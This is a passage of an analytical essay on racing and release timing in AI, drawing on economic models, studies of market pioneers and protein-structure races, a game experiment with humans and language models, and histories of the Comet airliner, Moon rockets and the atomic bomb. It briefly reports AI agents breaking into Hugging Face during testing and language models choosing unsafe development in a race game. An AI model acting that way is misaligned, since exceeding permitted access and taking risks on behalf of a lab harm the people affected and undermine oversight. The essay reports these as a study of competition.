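The case for delay is therefore strongest when the harm is irreversible and lab tests can detect it. Gans thinks lab tests work well for drugs and physical products but less well where the harm depends on how people respond. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial but change people's behavior over several years. By this reasoning, lab tests should be able to show before release whether a model gives useful help with a bioweapon, but not how it will affect education.

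Acemoglu and Lensman expect private firms to adopt a new technology too fast, and perhaps in the wrong sectors first, because the firms bear only part of the damage. AI disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. Temporarily banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors can correct the order of adoption. A tax at the same rate for every sector can slow adoption but doesn't change which sectors adopt first.

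### Using the time

A compulsory delay can even make products worse. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two firms whose products get better and safer with more work, but which must stop work when they submit a product for review. Suppose both would release after twelve months, and a regulator imposes a three-month wait. They submit after nine months instead, so customers get a less finished product on the same date.

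Qi finds that a minimum quality standard avoids this problem, because a firm cannot meet it by submitting early. But the review in this model never finds a fault or blocks a release. If the review included the tests that Choi and colleagues describe, those three months could keep an unsafe product off the market. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that a regulator first decide whether a product needs a controlled trial, then use the results to permit or forbid its release.

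Delaying a public release can also give outsiders time to prepare. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) models an AI system that helps both attackers and defenders find software flaws. An attacker only needs a working exploit, while a defender has to write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Giving both sides the system at once preserves the attacker's advantage, but giving it to defenders first lets them patch flaws while attackers still have an older model. The best length for this head start depends on how much money the lab loses by delaying the public release. The paper's estimates of what each side could do come from a panel of language models, so its finding that a head start helps defenders is more trustworthy than anyexact length it recommends.

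### When a product cannot be withdrawn

In the model of Choi and colleagues, an unsafe product does harm for one period and then leaves the market. If the harm instead continued and the firm had to pay for both periods, a firm in the first example would lose 0.10 by releasing alongside its rival and more by releasing alone. It would therefore wait, however large the first-mover advantage was.

But a company cannot pay more than it has, so if the first disaster bankrupts it, the later harm costs it nothing more and its payoffs are the same as before. At a market share of 80 percent, both firms still release. Irreversible harm makes firms more careful only if they expect to survive long enough to pay for it. And if the first failure is a catastrophe for everyone, a firm that waited to learn from its rival cannot use what it learned.

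Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, also makes release irreversible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI could withdraw a faulty update to GPT-4o in April 2025 but could not recall gpt-oss-120b after publishing its weights. Hosting sites can remove their copies, which stops many casual users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but the developer cannot make people who still have copies install a fix.

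Learning from use also becomes harder, because developers cannot monitor how people use the copies or trace misuse to its source, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes. But public weights let outside researchers study a model in ways that a company might not allow. Casper and colleagues suggest giving partial access first and publishing the weights later. This fits Gans's result for irreversible adoption, since the developer can learn from some users while it can still change its plans.

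Choi and colleagues recommend public support for open-weight models, because cheap alternatives reduce the first-mover advantage. That may well reduce the pressure to race, but their theoretical model depends on developers being able to withdraw a product, which they can't do once the weights are public. Even a company that keeps its weights private may be unable to undo the effects of a release. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which might be unable to stop students using chatbots even after learning that chatbots harm education.

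Harm during training doesn't affect any of these release decisions, because it has already happened by the time the firm chooses between releasing and waiting. But harm can also happen during testing, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and that makes waiting less attractive. In the 65 percent case above, suppose that testing an unsafe product cost its maker more than about 6 percent of a safe product's profit for one period, and that skipping the test would avoid this cost. Each firm would then release even if it expected its rival to wait.

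## What studies of pioneers and racing scientists have measured

The models above depend on how much of a market the first firm keeps and how much care competitors give up to stay ahead. Because AI labs are few and keep much of their work private, the most useful measurements come from studies of consumer products, structural biology and a game that volunteers played for small sums.

### Firms that entered a market first

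Research in the 1980s strongly supported entering a market first. Much of it relied on PIMS, a database in which businesses reported their own histories. Pioneers in PIMS had an average market share of about 29 percent, roughly twice that of late entrants, and almost half were market leaders.

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, objected that a survey of existing businesses leaves out every pioneer that has failed, an error known as survivorship bias. Suppose that ten firms each open up a new market, five fail, and each of the other five ends up with 20 percent of its market. A survey of the survivors would find an average share of 20 percent, but a firm deciding whether to go first should expect 10 percent, because it can't know whether it will survive.

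Faulty memories also made the data less reliable. In PIMS, 52 percent of businesses called themselves pioneers, sometimes several in the same market. A company that has dominated a market for decades can easily come to believe it was there from the start.

Golder and Tellis used accounts written while each market was forming, and drew on 450 articles and 125 books. They counted a firm as the pioneer if it was the first to sell in a category, and as a failure if it stopped selling there under its original brand. Their main results cover 36 categories, from chewing gum to personal computers. They also tracked the "early leader", the firm with the largest share when the market began to grow quickly.

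| | Failed | Average market share | Still or now the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneers in PIMS | Left out | About 29% | Almost half |
| Pioneers in the historical records | 47% | 10% | 11% |
| Early leaders in the historical records | 8% | 28% | 53% |

The surviving pioneers had an average market share of 19 percent, so leaving out the failures explains about half of the gap between the two estimates for pioneers. Golder and Tellis think most of the rest comes from mistaking early successes for pioneers. For instance, a 1986 study by Glen Urban and colleagues treated Miller Lite as the first light beer, but Trommer's Red Letter had gone on sale 14 years earlier.

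The choice of categories doesn't explain the result, because it should have favored pioneers. Twelve of the 36 categories came from a list of markets whose top brands in 1923 were nearly all still at or near the top in 1983, and another seven had famous pioneers. Even among those seven pioneers, two had failed and only two still led their categories.

Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years after in markets that began after the Second World War. Pampers, for example, arrived 11 years after Chux, the first disposable diaper. Golder and Tellis suggest that firms consider waiting, but this comparison also has a survivorship problem. A firm counts as an early leader only if it has already beaten its rivals, so the table leaves out all the followers that entered late and failed. The comparison shows that pioneers usually lose their lead, but not that a given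 firm would do better by entering later.

*First-Mover Advantages*, a 1988 review by Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, gives reasons why moving first can help or hurt a company. A pioneer can stay ahead in technology, or secure scarce assets before anyone else wants them. For an AI lab, those assets would include chips and electricity. But rivals can copy the pioneer, and technology or customers' needs can change. The pioneer may respond slowly to these changes, sometimes with good reason, because it earns more by selling its old product while it lasts than by defending its position.

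In historical records, two thirds of pioneers in durable goods failed, compared with 28 percent in nondurable goods. Golder and Tellis attribute the difference to faster technological change in durable goods. AI changes faster than either, so an AI pioneer's lead will probably be short unless something else protects it.

The firm that enters a market first may not be the one that improves fastest, so these findings don't count against rapid iteration. Gillette entered the safety-razor market 27 years after Star and kept its lead by constantly replacing its own razors. IBM sold its first mainframe computer two years after Remington Rand and dominated the market two years later. These are only examples, and the study did not measure how quickly each firm improved its products.

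The study also measures market share, not profit. The typical pioneer in the postwar categories led for five years, and some that later failed may have earned a good return by then. The products studied, such as diapers and razors, cannot help design their successors, whereas AI systems might. The results are therefore a reasonable guide to whether an early chatbot will keep its share of users, but not to whether a lead in AI research will last.

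### Scientists who feared being beaten

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measures whether hurrying makes work worse, which market shares can't show. It studies structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and upload them to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Credit goes mainly to whoever publishes first, and teams usually can't see how far their rivals have got.

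The archive calculates or checks several measures of quality, so scientists can't inflate their own scores. Hill and Stein combined three of them: how fine a detail the X-ray data can resolve, how well the proposed structure fits data the scientist set aside, and how many of its angles are chemically implausible. All three reflect how well a team did the work, regardless of the protein's importance. Hill and Stein measured speed as the time between collecting the X-ray data and uploading the structure. This excludes the time spent growing the crystal, which can take longer than any other step.

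Competition was harder to measure. Hill and Stein counted a race whenever a second team had already uploaded the same or a very similar protein by the time the first team's version became public. But scientists react to the rivals they fear, whether or not those rivals exist. Important proteins should attract more teams, so Hill and Stein also estimated how important each protein looked beforehand by predicting its citations from facts such as its organism and the number of earlier papers about it.

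Among 16,215 protein structures from ordinary laboratories, proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted importance had about a 10 percent chance of ending up in a race, compared with about 6 percent for those at the 10th percentile. Projects typically took 1.8 years. Scientists finished the more promising ones about two and a half months sooner, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

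The difficulty of solving important proteins seems to explain little of the quality gap. Adjusting for size and complexity reduced the gap by only a tenth, and individual scientists tended to do worse work on their more important projects. The best check comes from another 4,219 structures by structural-genomics groups, which receive public money to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other laboratories, so they have much less to gain from being first.

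These groups also did somewhat worse on important proteins, but the drop was much smaller. After subtracting it, Hill and Stein estimate that competition lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations and shortened projects by about four months. They consider the quality estimate conservative because the genomics groups may compete a little too. On the least important proteins, where nobody had much reason to rush, both kinds of laboratory did about equally good work.

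A more direct comparison gives weaker evidence. Structures that ended up in a race took about five months less than the others, but their quality was only 0.02 standard deviations lower, which is indistinguishable from zero. Hill and Stein attribute this to their measure of races, which misses cases where scientists feared a rival who never appeared. They again found lower quality when they used human proteins, which attract more competition, as a stand-in for races. That method works only if human proteins don't differ from others in other ways that affect quality. A survey experiment offers further support, since scientists in several fields planned to work faster and run fewer checks when the researchers described a project as highly competitive.

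Quality suffered when scientists saved time on the structure itself, not whenever they finished sooner. The genomics groups uploaded their structures more than a year sooner than other laboratories on average, largely because they seldom stopped to write a paper. An AI lab that releases a model sooner by shortening its legal review likewise takes a different risk from one that shortens its safety tests.

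Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality, which partly supports releasing early and fixing things afterward. But improving a structure usually requires a new experiment, which costs around $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that repairing rushed structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. It would have been cheaper for the first team to take more care, although the estimate doesn't subtract the value of having a rough structure a few months earlier.

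### What second place costs

Losing one of these races hurts scientists less than the rush might suggest. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein compare teams that won a race with teams that lost. The losers were less likely to publish in top journals and received 21 percent fewer citations. But according to Hill and Stein's 2023 draft, the losers were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish at all.

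Scientists therefore cut corners in a contest where second place is still rewarded fairly well, whereas many racing models give the whole prize to the winner. Gan calculates that making the prize less lopsided may slow a race, but the protein data suggest that even a moderate advantage to being first can make people hurry.

AI labs resemble these laboratories in that they work in secret and their most valuable projects attract the most rivals. But a poor protein structure mostly wastes other scientists' time, and anyone with the money can redo it. Biologists also agree on how to measure the quality of a structure, whereas nobody has a comparable measure of whether a frontier model is safe, so an AI lab that cuts corners may be harder to catch.

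The races in the data also took place before 2019. In July 2021, researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, an AI system (Hill and Stein, 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*), so racing to solve a protein's structure by experiment may be less common now.

### A race played for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han reported a game designed to show how competitors respond to each other move by move, which the studies of firms and scientists don't show. They recruited people online, paired them up and asked each to run a company in a technology race. Their regressions cover 338 participants.

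In each round, both players simultaneously chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more immediately. Two safe players earned 1 unit each and two unsafe players earned 2 each, while an unsafe player facing a safe one earned 2.4 and the safe player earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

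A winner who had played unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Players who lost the race faced no setback. The table below shows the expected payoffs for a race of nine rounds, the average length. Its last column shows what players did from the second round on.

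| Maximum risk | Each player's payoff if both always play safe | Each player's payoff if both always play unsafe | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always chose unsafe development would lose almost everything. But mutual safety is hard to maintain, because a player who makes a single unsafe move against an opponent who makes none wins the whole prize at a 10 percent risk, an outcome worth about 99 units.

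Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, both of which failed. They expected people to play safer at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and people's taste for gambling, measured beforehand, to predict their choices.

The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted. Unsafe play was more common in that group, but its members played at a different time and came from different places. Among the participants included in the regressions, 69 percent of that group were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference in unsafe play is not statistically significant in the regressions that adjust for nationality and other traits, so it is weak evidence that people respond to the level of risk.

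The findings about rivals are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them after their predictions had failed. The clearest is that people copied their opponents. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just made one, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 70 percent. This resembles the behavior Fudenberg and Koh rely on, in which a firm can hold its rival back by threatening to speed up. However, the estimate is a correlation, because each move depends on the whole history of the game.

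The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just played safe, those who were ahead made fewer unsafe choices, but this result is barely significant (p = 0.048) and loses significance when the regression leaves out players' opening moves. When the player had just made an unsafe move and the opponent a safe one, the estimate is reversed, with players who were ahead making more unsafe choices.

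The rules may also exaggerate any such effect. Only a winner can suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up risks nothing by playing unsafe. In the models of shared risk, by contrast, a laggard that causes a disaster suffers along with everyone else. Real laggards in AI may have less reason to take risks than these players did.

The experiment shows that people playing for a few pounds tend to match a rival's risks. It can't show whether having a rival makes people less careful, because every participant had one. Unlike the participants, AI executives have boards, regulators and reputations to think about, and they have far more than nine rounds to learn.

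### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, a team that included Fernández Domingos and Han tested AI models on the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 340 human players with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with 60 players per model. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent.

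People also varied more than most of the models did. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns. The humans' games included all eleven, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fit one of two. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54 percent, but about half of its games fit none of the patterns, so similar averages can come from quite different behavior.

Some models' prompts included a few words describing the company's executive. Changing that description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised these models' unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among the human players, measured taste for risk made almost no difference.

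It is unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested understanding on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the result of a move only 22 percent of the time and an expected payoff 17 percent of the time. Such a model could seem reckless because it miscalculates. The larger models may well do better, but we can't tell from their choices alone.

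These results are weak evidence of how the people who run AI labs behave. They would matter more if a lab let AI agents decide how fast to develop or release a product, because the wording of the agents' instructions could then determine how much risk the lab took.

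## Jet airliners and rockets: learning from failures in flight

A company that builds aircraft or rockets can look for faults on the ground or let them appear in flight. De Havilland, the British maker of the first jet airliner, tested its cabin harder than the rules required and still missed a fatal fault. SpaceX has lost far more vehicles, yet it made about half of the world's orbital launches in 2025. Both companies tested a great deal, but their tests could reveal different things, and their failures had different consequences.

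### The Comet's cabin

De Havilland's Comet began carrying passengers on May 2, 1952. It was about 55 percent faster than the best propeller airliners, and *Popular Mechanics* put Britain's lead in jet travel at three to five years.

To use its jet engines economically, the Comet had to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners. The difference in pressure between the cabin and the outside air was therefore about 50 percent greater than usual. Every flight stretched the cabin's thin metal skin and then let it relax. In a process called fatigue, a load far too small to break metal at once can, if repeated often enough, start a crack that grows until the metal breaks.

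British rules required a cabin to withstand 1.33 times its working pressure without permanent damage, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). De Havilland tested its cabin to twice the working pressure. The company, the regulator and other experts believed a cabin that survived this test would not fail from fatigue in service.

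By the middle of 1952, engineers had begun to doubt that belief. In July 1953, when Comets had been carrying passengers for over a year, de Havilland took the front section of a cabin from its earlier tests and pressurized it another 16,000 times. The skin cracked at the corner of a window after about 18,000 pressurizations in all. The company expected each Comet to make about 10,000 flights, so the margin looked ample.

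On January 10, 1954, a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba after 1,290 pressurized flights, killing all 35 people on board. BOAC, the British state airline, stopped flying its Comets while engineers modified them to address every cause they could think of, including fire and fatigue in the wings, but they did not consider fatigue in the cabin. Flights resumed on March 23. Sixteen days later, another Comet broke up near Naples after 900 flights, killing 21 people.

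### Why the test gave the wrong answer

Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough put a complete Comet fuselage in a tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate flights. Water hardly compresses, so a rupture would release little energy and leave the evidence intact. The cabin burst at the corner of an escape-hatch window after 1,230 real flights and about 1,830 simulated ones. Searchers then recovered part of the Elba aircraft's roof, which had a fatigue crack beside an aerial window. Neither break began at an ordinary passenger window, although popular accounts blame the Comet's square passenger windows.

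The US Federal Aviation Administration's case study *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* traces the misleading result to de Havilland's decision to use one test section twice. The test at double pressure had stretched the metal at the window corners too far for it to spring back. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal squeezed those corners, which made them much slower to crack. The passenger Comets had never been through that test, so their window corners lacked this protection. The test section lasted 14 times as long as the Elba aircraft.

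The fuselage section that de Havilland tested was also incomplete. The company had closed its open end with a stiff bulkhead near the most critical windows, which may have changed the stresses around them. De Havilland's calculations missed the problem too, because they averaged the stress over two or three inches of skin. Farnborough's measurements implied that the stress peaked at the very edge of the window, at about two thirds of the metal's breaking strength.

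De Havilland needed to test a complete cabin that had not been through a strength test, as British rules have required since 1956. Pressurizing the same section more times would have been just as misleading. The cabin in the Farnborough tank failed eleven weeks after the Naples crash, so a similar test begun in July 1953 could well have found the fault before the Elba crash, even though nearly 25,000 hours of flying had not revealed it.

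The court did not blame de Havilland for the design, which followed what engineers then considered good practice. The return to service in March 1954 is harder to defend, because nobody knew what had caused the first crash. At the inquiry, a lawyer asked P. B. Walker, who led Farnborough's work on structures, what safe life he would give a Comet fuselage from the tank test. "I shouldn't have thought it was worth flying at all," he replied, according to The Press' *Comet Inquiry* (1954).

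### How Boeing and Douglas took the market

The crashes kept the Comet out of airline service for four years. Airlines canceled their orders for the Comet 2, and de Havilland delivered only 76 of the redesigned Comet 4. Boeing built more than 800 of its 707s, and Douglas built 556 DC-8s.

The American companies learned from the Comet's accidents without having to suffer them. De Havilland had given critical parts a "safe life", after which the airline would repair or replace them. As the FAA explains, Boeing and others used a "fail-safe" design, with spare paths for the load and features to stop a crack from spreading. John Cunningham, de Havilland's chief test pilot, said people from Boeing and Douglas had privately admitted that the same thing would have happened to them if the Comet had not come first. Cunningham was not a neutral witness, but the claim is plausible because the experts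 of the time shared de Havilland's mistaken belief about fatigue.

The Comet lost the market partly because of the accidents and partly because the 707 outperformed it. On October 4, 1958, BOAC used the Comet 4 to open the first transatlantic jet service, about three weeks before Pan American began flying the 707 across the Atlantic. De Havilland was first again, but the 707 was faster, cheaper to run per seat and able to carry roughly twice as many people. The Comet usually had to refuel in Newfoundland on its way west. BOAC itself had agreed in 1956 to buy 707s.

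Boeing also had advantages at home. It could sell to the world's largest group of airlines, and it developed the 707 alongside a tanker aircraft for the US Air Force. But Douglas sold hundreds of DC-8s without a military version, so airlines evidently wanted large, long-range jets no matter who had paid to develop them.

Without the crashes, de Havilland would probably have sold many more aircraft in the mid-1950s. Pan American had ordered the Comet 3, a larger version meant for the Atlantic, before it turned to the American jets in 1955. But even a safe Comet 3 would have faced a much bigger rival by the end of the decade. Boeing won mostly because its jet was larger and had a longer range, but the accidents kept de Havilland from earning much from its early lead. That lead would probably have been short anyway, as it was for many of the pioneers that Golder and Tellis studied.

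### Two Moon rockets

Rocket engineers can learn from a crash more cheaply than airliner engineers can, because they can fly without anyone on board. Even so, most of them fire a complete first stage on the ground before they risk it in the air:

| Rocket | First flight | Complete first stage fired on the ground first? | First flight to reach orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn V | 1967 | Yes | First |
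| N1 | 1969 | No | None in four |
| Falcon 1 | 2006 | Yes | Fourth |
| Falcon 9 | 2010 | Yes | First |
| Space Launch System | 2022 | Yes | First |
| Starship | 2023 | Briefly, with 31 of 33 engines | Fourteenth |

NASA's Saturn V and the Soviet N1, both built to take people to the Moon, flew with all their real stages from the first launch. The more gradual method was to fly a real first stage with dummy stages on top, then replace the dummies over several flights. Flying all the real stages at once saved years if they worked, but could waste a whole rocket if one failed.

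NASA reduced the risk by firing each stage on a test stand before it flew. The first Saturn V flew well. The second, in April 1968, shook violently and lost two second-stage engines, and its third stage failed to restart. Engineers traced the engine trouble to small fuel lines that had passed their ground tests. In those tests, liquefied and frozen air had collected on the cold lines and damped their vibration, but there was no air in space. The engineers reproduced the failure in a vacuum chamber and redesigned the lines, and the next Saturn V carried a crew around the Moon that December. NASA could move so fast because it had already ruled out most other causes on the ground.

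The N1's designers never fired its complete first stage before flight. The stage had 30 engines, and the program lacked the time and money to build a test stand large enough for it. They also couldn't fire an engine before installing it, because some of its valves worked only once. Instead, they fired two engines from each batch of six and, if both worked, installed the other four. If a batch contained one bad engine, this check would miss it two times out of three.

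With so many engines, small defects mattered. If each engine has a 99 percent chance of working, all 30 of the N1's will work only 74 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the Saturn V's five. The N1 could keep flying after losing a few engines, but only if its control system responded correctly and the failed engines did not damage anything else.

On the N1's first flight, in February 1969, the control system wrongly shut down two engines seconds after liftoff, and the rocket was lost about a minute later. In July an engine exploded on the second N1, which fell back onto its launchpad and destroyed the pad. The third rolled out of control in June 1971. The fourth exploded in November 1972, seconds before its first stage was due to finish firing.

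The Soviet engineers were learning. They had nearly finished a fifth rocket, with new engines that they could fire before flight, when the government suspended the program in 1974. The program also failed partly because it was behind, since the Soviet Union had started later than the United States and spent less. To stay in the race, the program gave up the missing test, among other things.

### SpaceX's failures

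SpaceX, which Elon Musk founded in 2002, lost its first three Falcon 1 rockets. A corroded nut caused a fuel leak and a fire in 2006. In 2007 propellant sloshed in the upper stage and sent it out of control. In August 2008 the first stage ran into the second just after they separated.

Like the Saturn V's fuel-line problem, the third failure had a cause that ground tests could not have shown clearly. SpaceX had fitted a new engine that kept pushing slightly after shutdown. The leftover pressure was lower than sea-level air pressure, so it barely registered on a test stand, but in space it was enough to drive the two stages together. Engineers lengthened the pause between shutdown and separation, and the next Falcon 1 reached orbit eight weeks after the failure.

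Musk had put about $100 million into SpaceX and has said that a fourth failure would have ended it. Survivorship bias makes Falcon 1 weaker evidence for learning from crashes than it may seem. SpaceX also had help from NASA, which was already giving it development money before Falcon 1 reached orbit and in December 2008 awarded it a $1.6 billion contract to carry cargo to the International Space Station.

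The approach was cheap. SpaceX spent about $390 million developing Falcon 1 and the first version of the much larger Falcon 9. NASA later used its cost models to estimate that developing Falcon 9 alone would have cost $1.7 billion to $4 billion.

With Falcon 9, SpaceX made failures even cheaper by practicing landings during customers' launches. Other companies let the first stage, or booster, fall into the sea after a few minutes' use. SpaceX tried to land it with leftover fuel after the upper stage had gone on with the customer's cargo. In January 2015, a booster ran out of the hydraulic fluid that moved its steering fins and crashed into a landing ship. In April, another came down on the ship but tipped over because a sticky valve had slowed its engine's response. A booster landed safely that December, and SpaceX first reused one in 2017. By the end of 2025, its boosters had landed more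 than 500 times.

Some of SpaceX's failures destroyed its customers' cargo. A Falcon 9 broke apart in June 2015 while carrying supplies to the space station, and another exploded on its launchpad in September 2016 with an Israeli company's satellite on board. The 2016 explosion was caused partly by how SpaceX loaded very cold helium and oxygen, a technique it was still refining. Customers shared the risk of changes to how the rocket flew or was fueled, but not the risk of the landing experiments, which began after the customer's part of the flight.

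### Starship

SpaceX is using the same method to develop Starship, the largest rocket ever flown. Its first flight, in April 2023, lost several engines and tore up the concrete beneath the launchpad. SpaceX aimed most of the early flights just short of orbit, so that an upper stage that lost control would fall back to Earth instead of staying in orbit. In October 2024 the launch tower caught a returning booster in its mechanical arms.

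Starship first reached orbit on September 28, 2026, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026). It released 26 of SpaceX's own Starlink satellites, but an engine shut down early during the ascent and the mission was cut short. On the fifteenth flight, in November, SpaceX hoped to catch both the booster and the upper stage. The booster had to divert to the sea and exploded before splashdown, according to EconoTimes' *Starship Flight 15 Catches Ship as Super Heavy Explodes Before Splashdown* (2026). The upper stage flew for 22.5 hours before the tower's arms caught it, according to Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026).

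SpaceX made those fifteen flights in 43 months, while the Soviet Union made four N1 flights in 45. Starship's booster has 33 engines, so the N1's 30 engines alone do not explain its failure. SpaceX can fire its engines before a flight and has far better computers to control them than the N1 had.

Starship has not yet succeeded commercially. In 2021 NASA agreed to pay $2.9 billion for a version that would land astronauts on the Moon, a mission then planned for 2024. NextLiftoff's *Starship launch schedule* lists a demonstration of the lander in Earth orbit for no earlier than June 2027. The delay shows that fast development cycles don't always lead to early delivery, although nobody else has built a comparable rocket in the meantime.

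### Slow programs that still had to learn in flight

NASA took the opposite approach with its Space Launch System (SLS). A 2010 law called for the rocket to be ready by the end of 2016. Engineers fired its complete core stage for eight minutes in 2021, and it flew successfully in November 2022, nearly six years late. In April 2026 it carried four astronauts around the Moon.

This record was expensive. NASA's inspector general estimated in 2021 that each of the first four launches would cost $4.1 billion, including the Orion crew capsule and ground systems. NASA has since canceled some of the planned upgrades and related equipment. Dinner (2026) reported in *NASA's canceled Artemis hardware contracts reached $5.9 billion, audit finds* that NASA had been on track to pay nearly half a billion dollars for a single stage adapter.

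Ground tests didn't find every problem with NASA's Orion capsule. On its 2022 flight, the heat shield lost pieces of charred material during reentry. NASA took two years to explain why and flew the next mission on a different reentry path. With a cheaper rocket, NASA could have checked its explanation on another uncrewed flight, but at $4.1 billion a launch it had good reason not to.

Boeing developed its Starliner capsule slowly but did not test it thoroughly. In 2014 NASA hired Boeing for $4.2 billion and SpaceX for $2.6 billion to carry astronauts to the space station. On Starliner's first uncrewed flight, in December 2019, its clock was 11 hours off, so it wasted fuel and did not reach the station. Boeing had tested the mission software in pieces, without running a test of the whole flight from launch to docking. SpaceX's capsule first carried astronauts in May 2020, after an earlier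 capsule had exploded in a ground test with nobody inside.

Starliner did not carry a crew until June 2024. Several thrusters then performed badly and helium leaked, so NASA sent the capsule home empty. Its two astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025, after more than nine months on the station (Spaceflight Now, *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year*, 2026). NASA later classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category.

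NASA's investigation produced 61 recommendations, according to Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026). Boeing has changed the capsule's service module to manage heat better, and NASA plans to evaluate the changes on an uncrewed flight before flying astronauts on Starliner again in 2028. As of late October, the uncrewed flight was due in January 2027, according to Emily B's *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (2026). Boeing has lost more than $2 billion on the program.

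### Why flight testing worked for Falcon 9 and not for the N1

A failed landing test cost SpaceX little beyond some fuel, the landing legs and damage to the ship, because the company had already sold the launch and the booster would otherwise have ended up in the sea. An N1 launch cost an estimated $1.8 billion in 2025 dollars, and a failure at any point lost the whole rocket.

SpaceX also learned more from each attempt. By the time a booster tried to land, everything before the landing had worked, so engineers could concentrate on the few new steps and had measurements of each one. They could tell a shortage of hydraulic fluid from a sticky valve and fix the problem before the next try. The N1's engineers found causes for their failures too, but all four flights ended before the first stage had finished, so they still did not know how the upper stages would behave in flight.

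SpaceX could pay for another attempt because customers were buying launches whether or not the boosters landed. The N1 depended on funding from a government that wanted to reach the Moon first. Apollo 11 landed there 17 days after the second N1 destroyed its launchpad, and after that each new failure made the program harder to justify. A project valued only for coming first can lose its funding as soon as someone else gets there, even if its engineers are close to solving the problem.

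Finally, Falcon 9's failed landings harmed almost nobody outside SpaceX. The landing ships had no crew, and SpaceX could repair them. In 1969, an N1 rocket fell back onto its launchpad, which contributed to a delay of nearly two years before the next flight. The Comet's failures were far worse, because they killed passengers and left the evidence on the seabed.

These advantages are smaller for Starship. Musk expected SpaceX to spend about $2 billion on it in 2023, a sum that would have ended the company when it was flying Falcon 1. Starship's failures also affect more people outside the company. One upper stage broke up in January 2025 and another in March, scattering debris near the Bahamas and the Turks and Caicos Islands and forcing airliners to divert or wait. SpaceX could afford to lose the rockets and could learn from the failures, but the people on those flights had not agreed to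 take part in a test.

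## The atomic bomb: a race won and a lead of four years

People who want a government to race for advanced AI often cite the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs. In 2024 a US congressional commission called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) says the case for racing assumes that the first state to build superintelligent AI will gain a decisive military advantage. The atomic bomb offers a rare test of that idea, because the United States was the only country to have one from 1945 to 1949. The comparison has limits, since AI has so many uses besides weapons that most scholars don't consider competition in AI as a whole an arms race, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025).

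### Paying for speed

The American program started slowly. President Roosevelt approved uranium research in October 1939 because he thought it too risky to let Hitler alone have such a bomb, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). But the government spent only $15 million over the next three years. When British scientists reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, the head of the American committee filed the report without showing it to his scientists, according to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). Mark Oliphant, a physicist working in Britain, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had acted on it.

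In September 1942 the Army put Leslie Groves in charge. The program spent about $1.8 billion over the next three years, or roughly $30 billion in 2016 dollars. That was more than a hundred times what it had spent in the previous three years, but equal to only nine days of American war spending. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944.

Groves used the money to try several methods at once. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form needed for a bomb, and separating it is hard because it is chemically identical to the rest. The alternative was to turn some of the other uranium into plutonium in a reactor and extract the plutonium chemically.

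| Method | Share of the project's cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | 26% | Did much of the uranium separation |
| Electromagnetic separation | 24% | Worked well, but cost the most for the amount of separation |
| Thermal diffusion | 1% | Joined late, for the first stage of separation |
| Centrifuges | Small | Canceled in November 1942 |
| Plutonium production at Hanford | 20% | Supplied the plutonium bombs |

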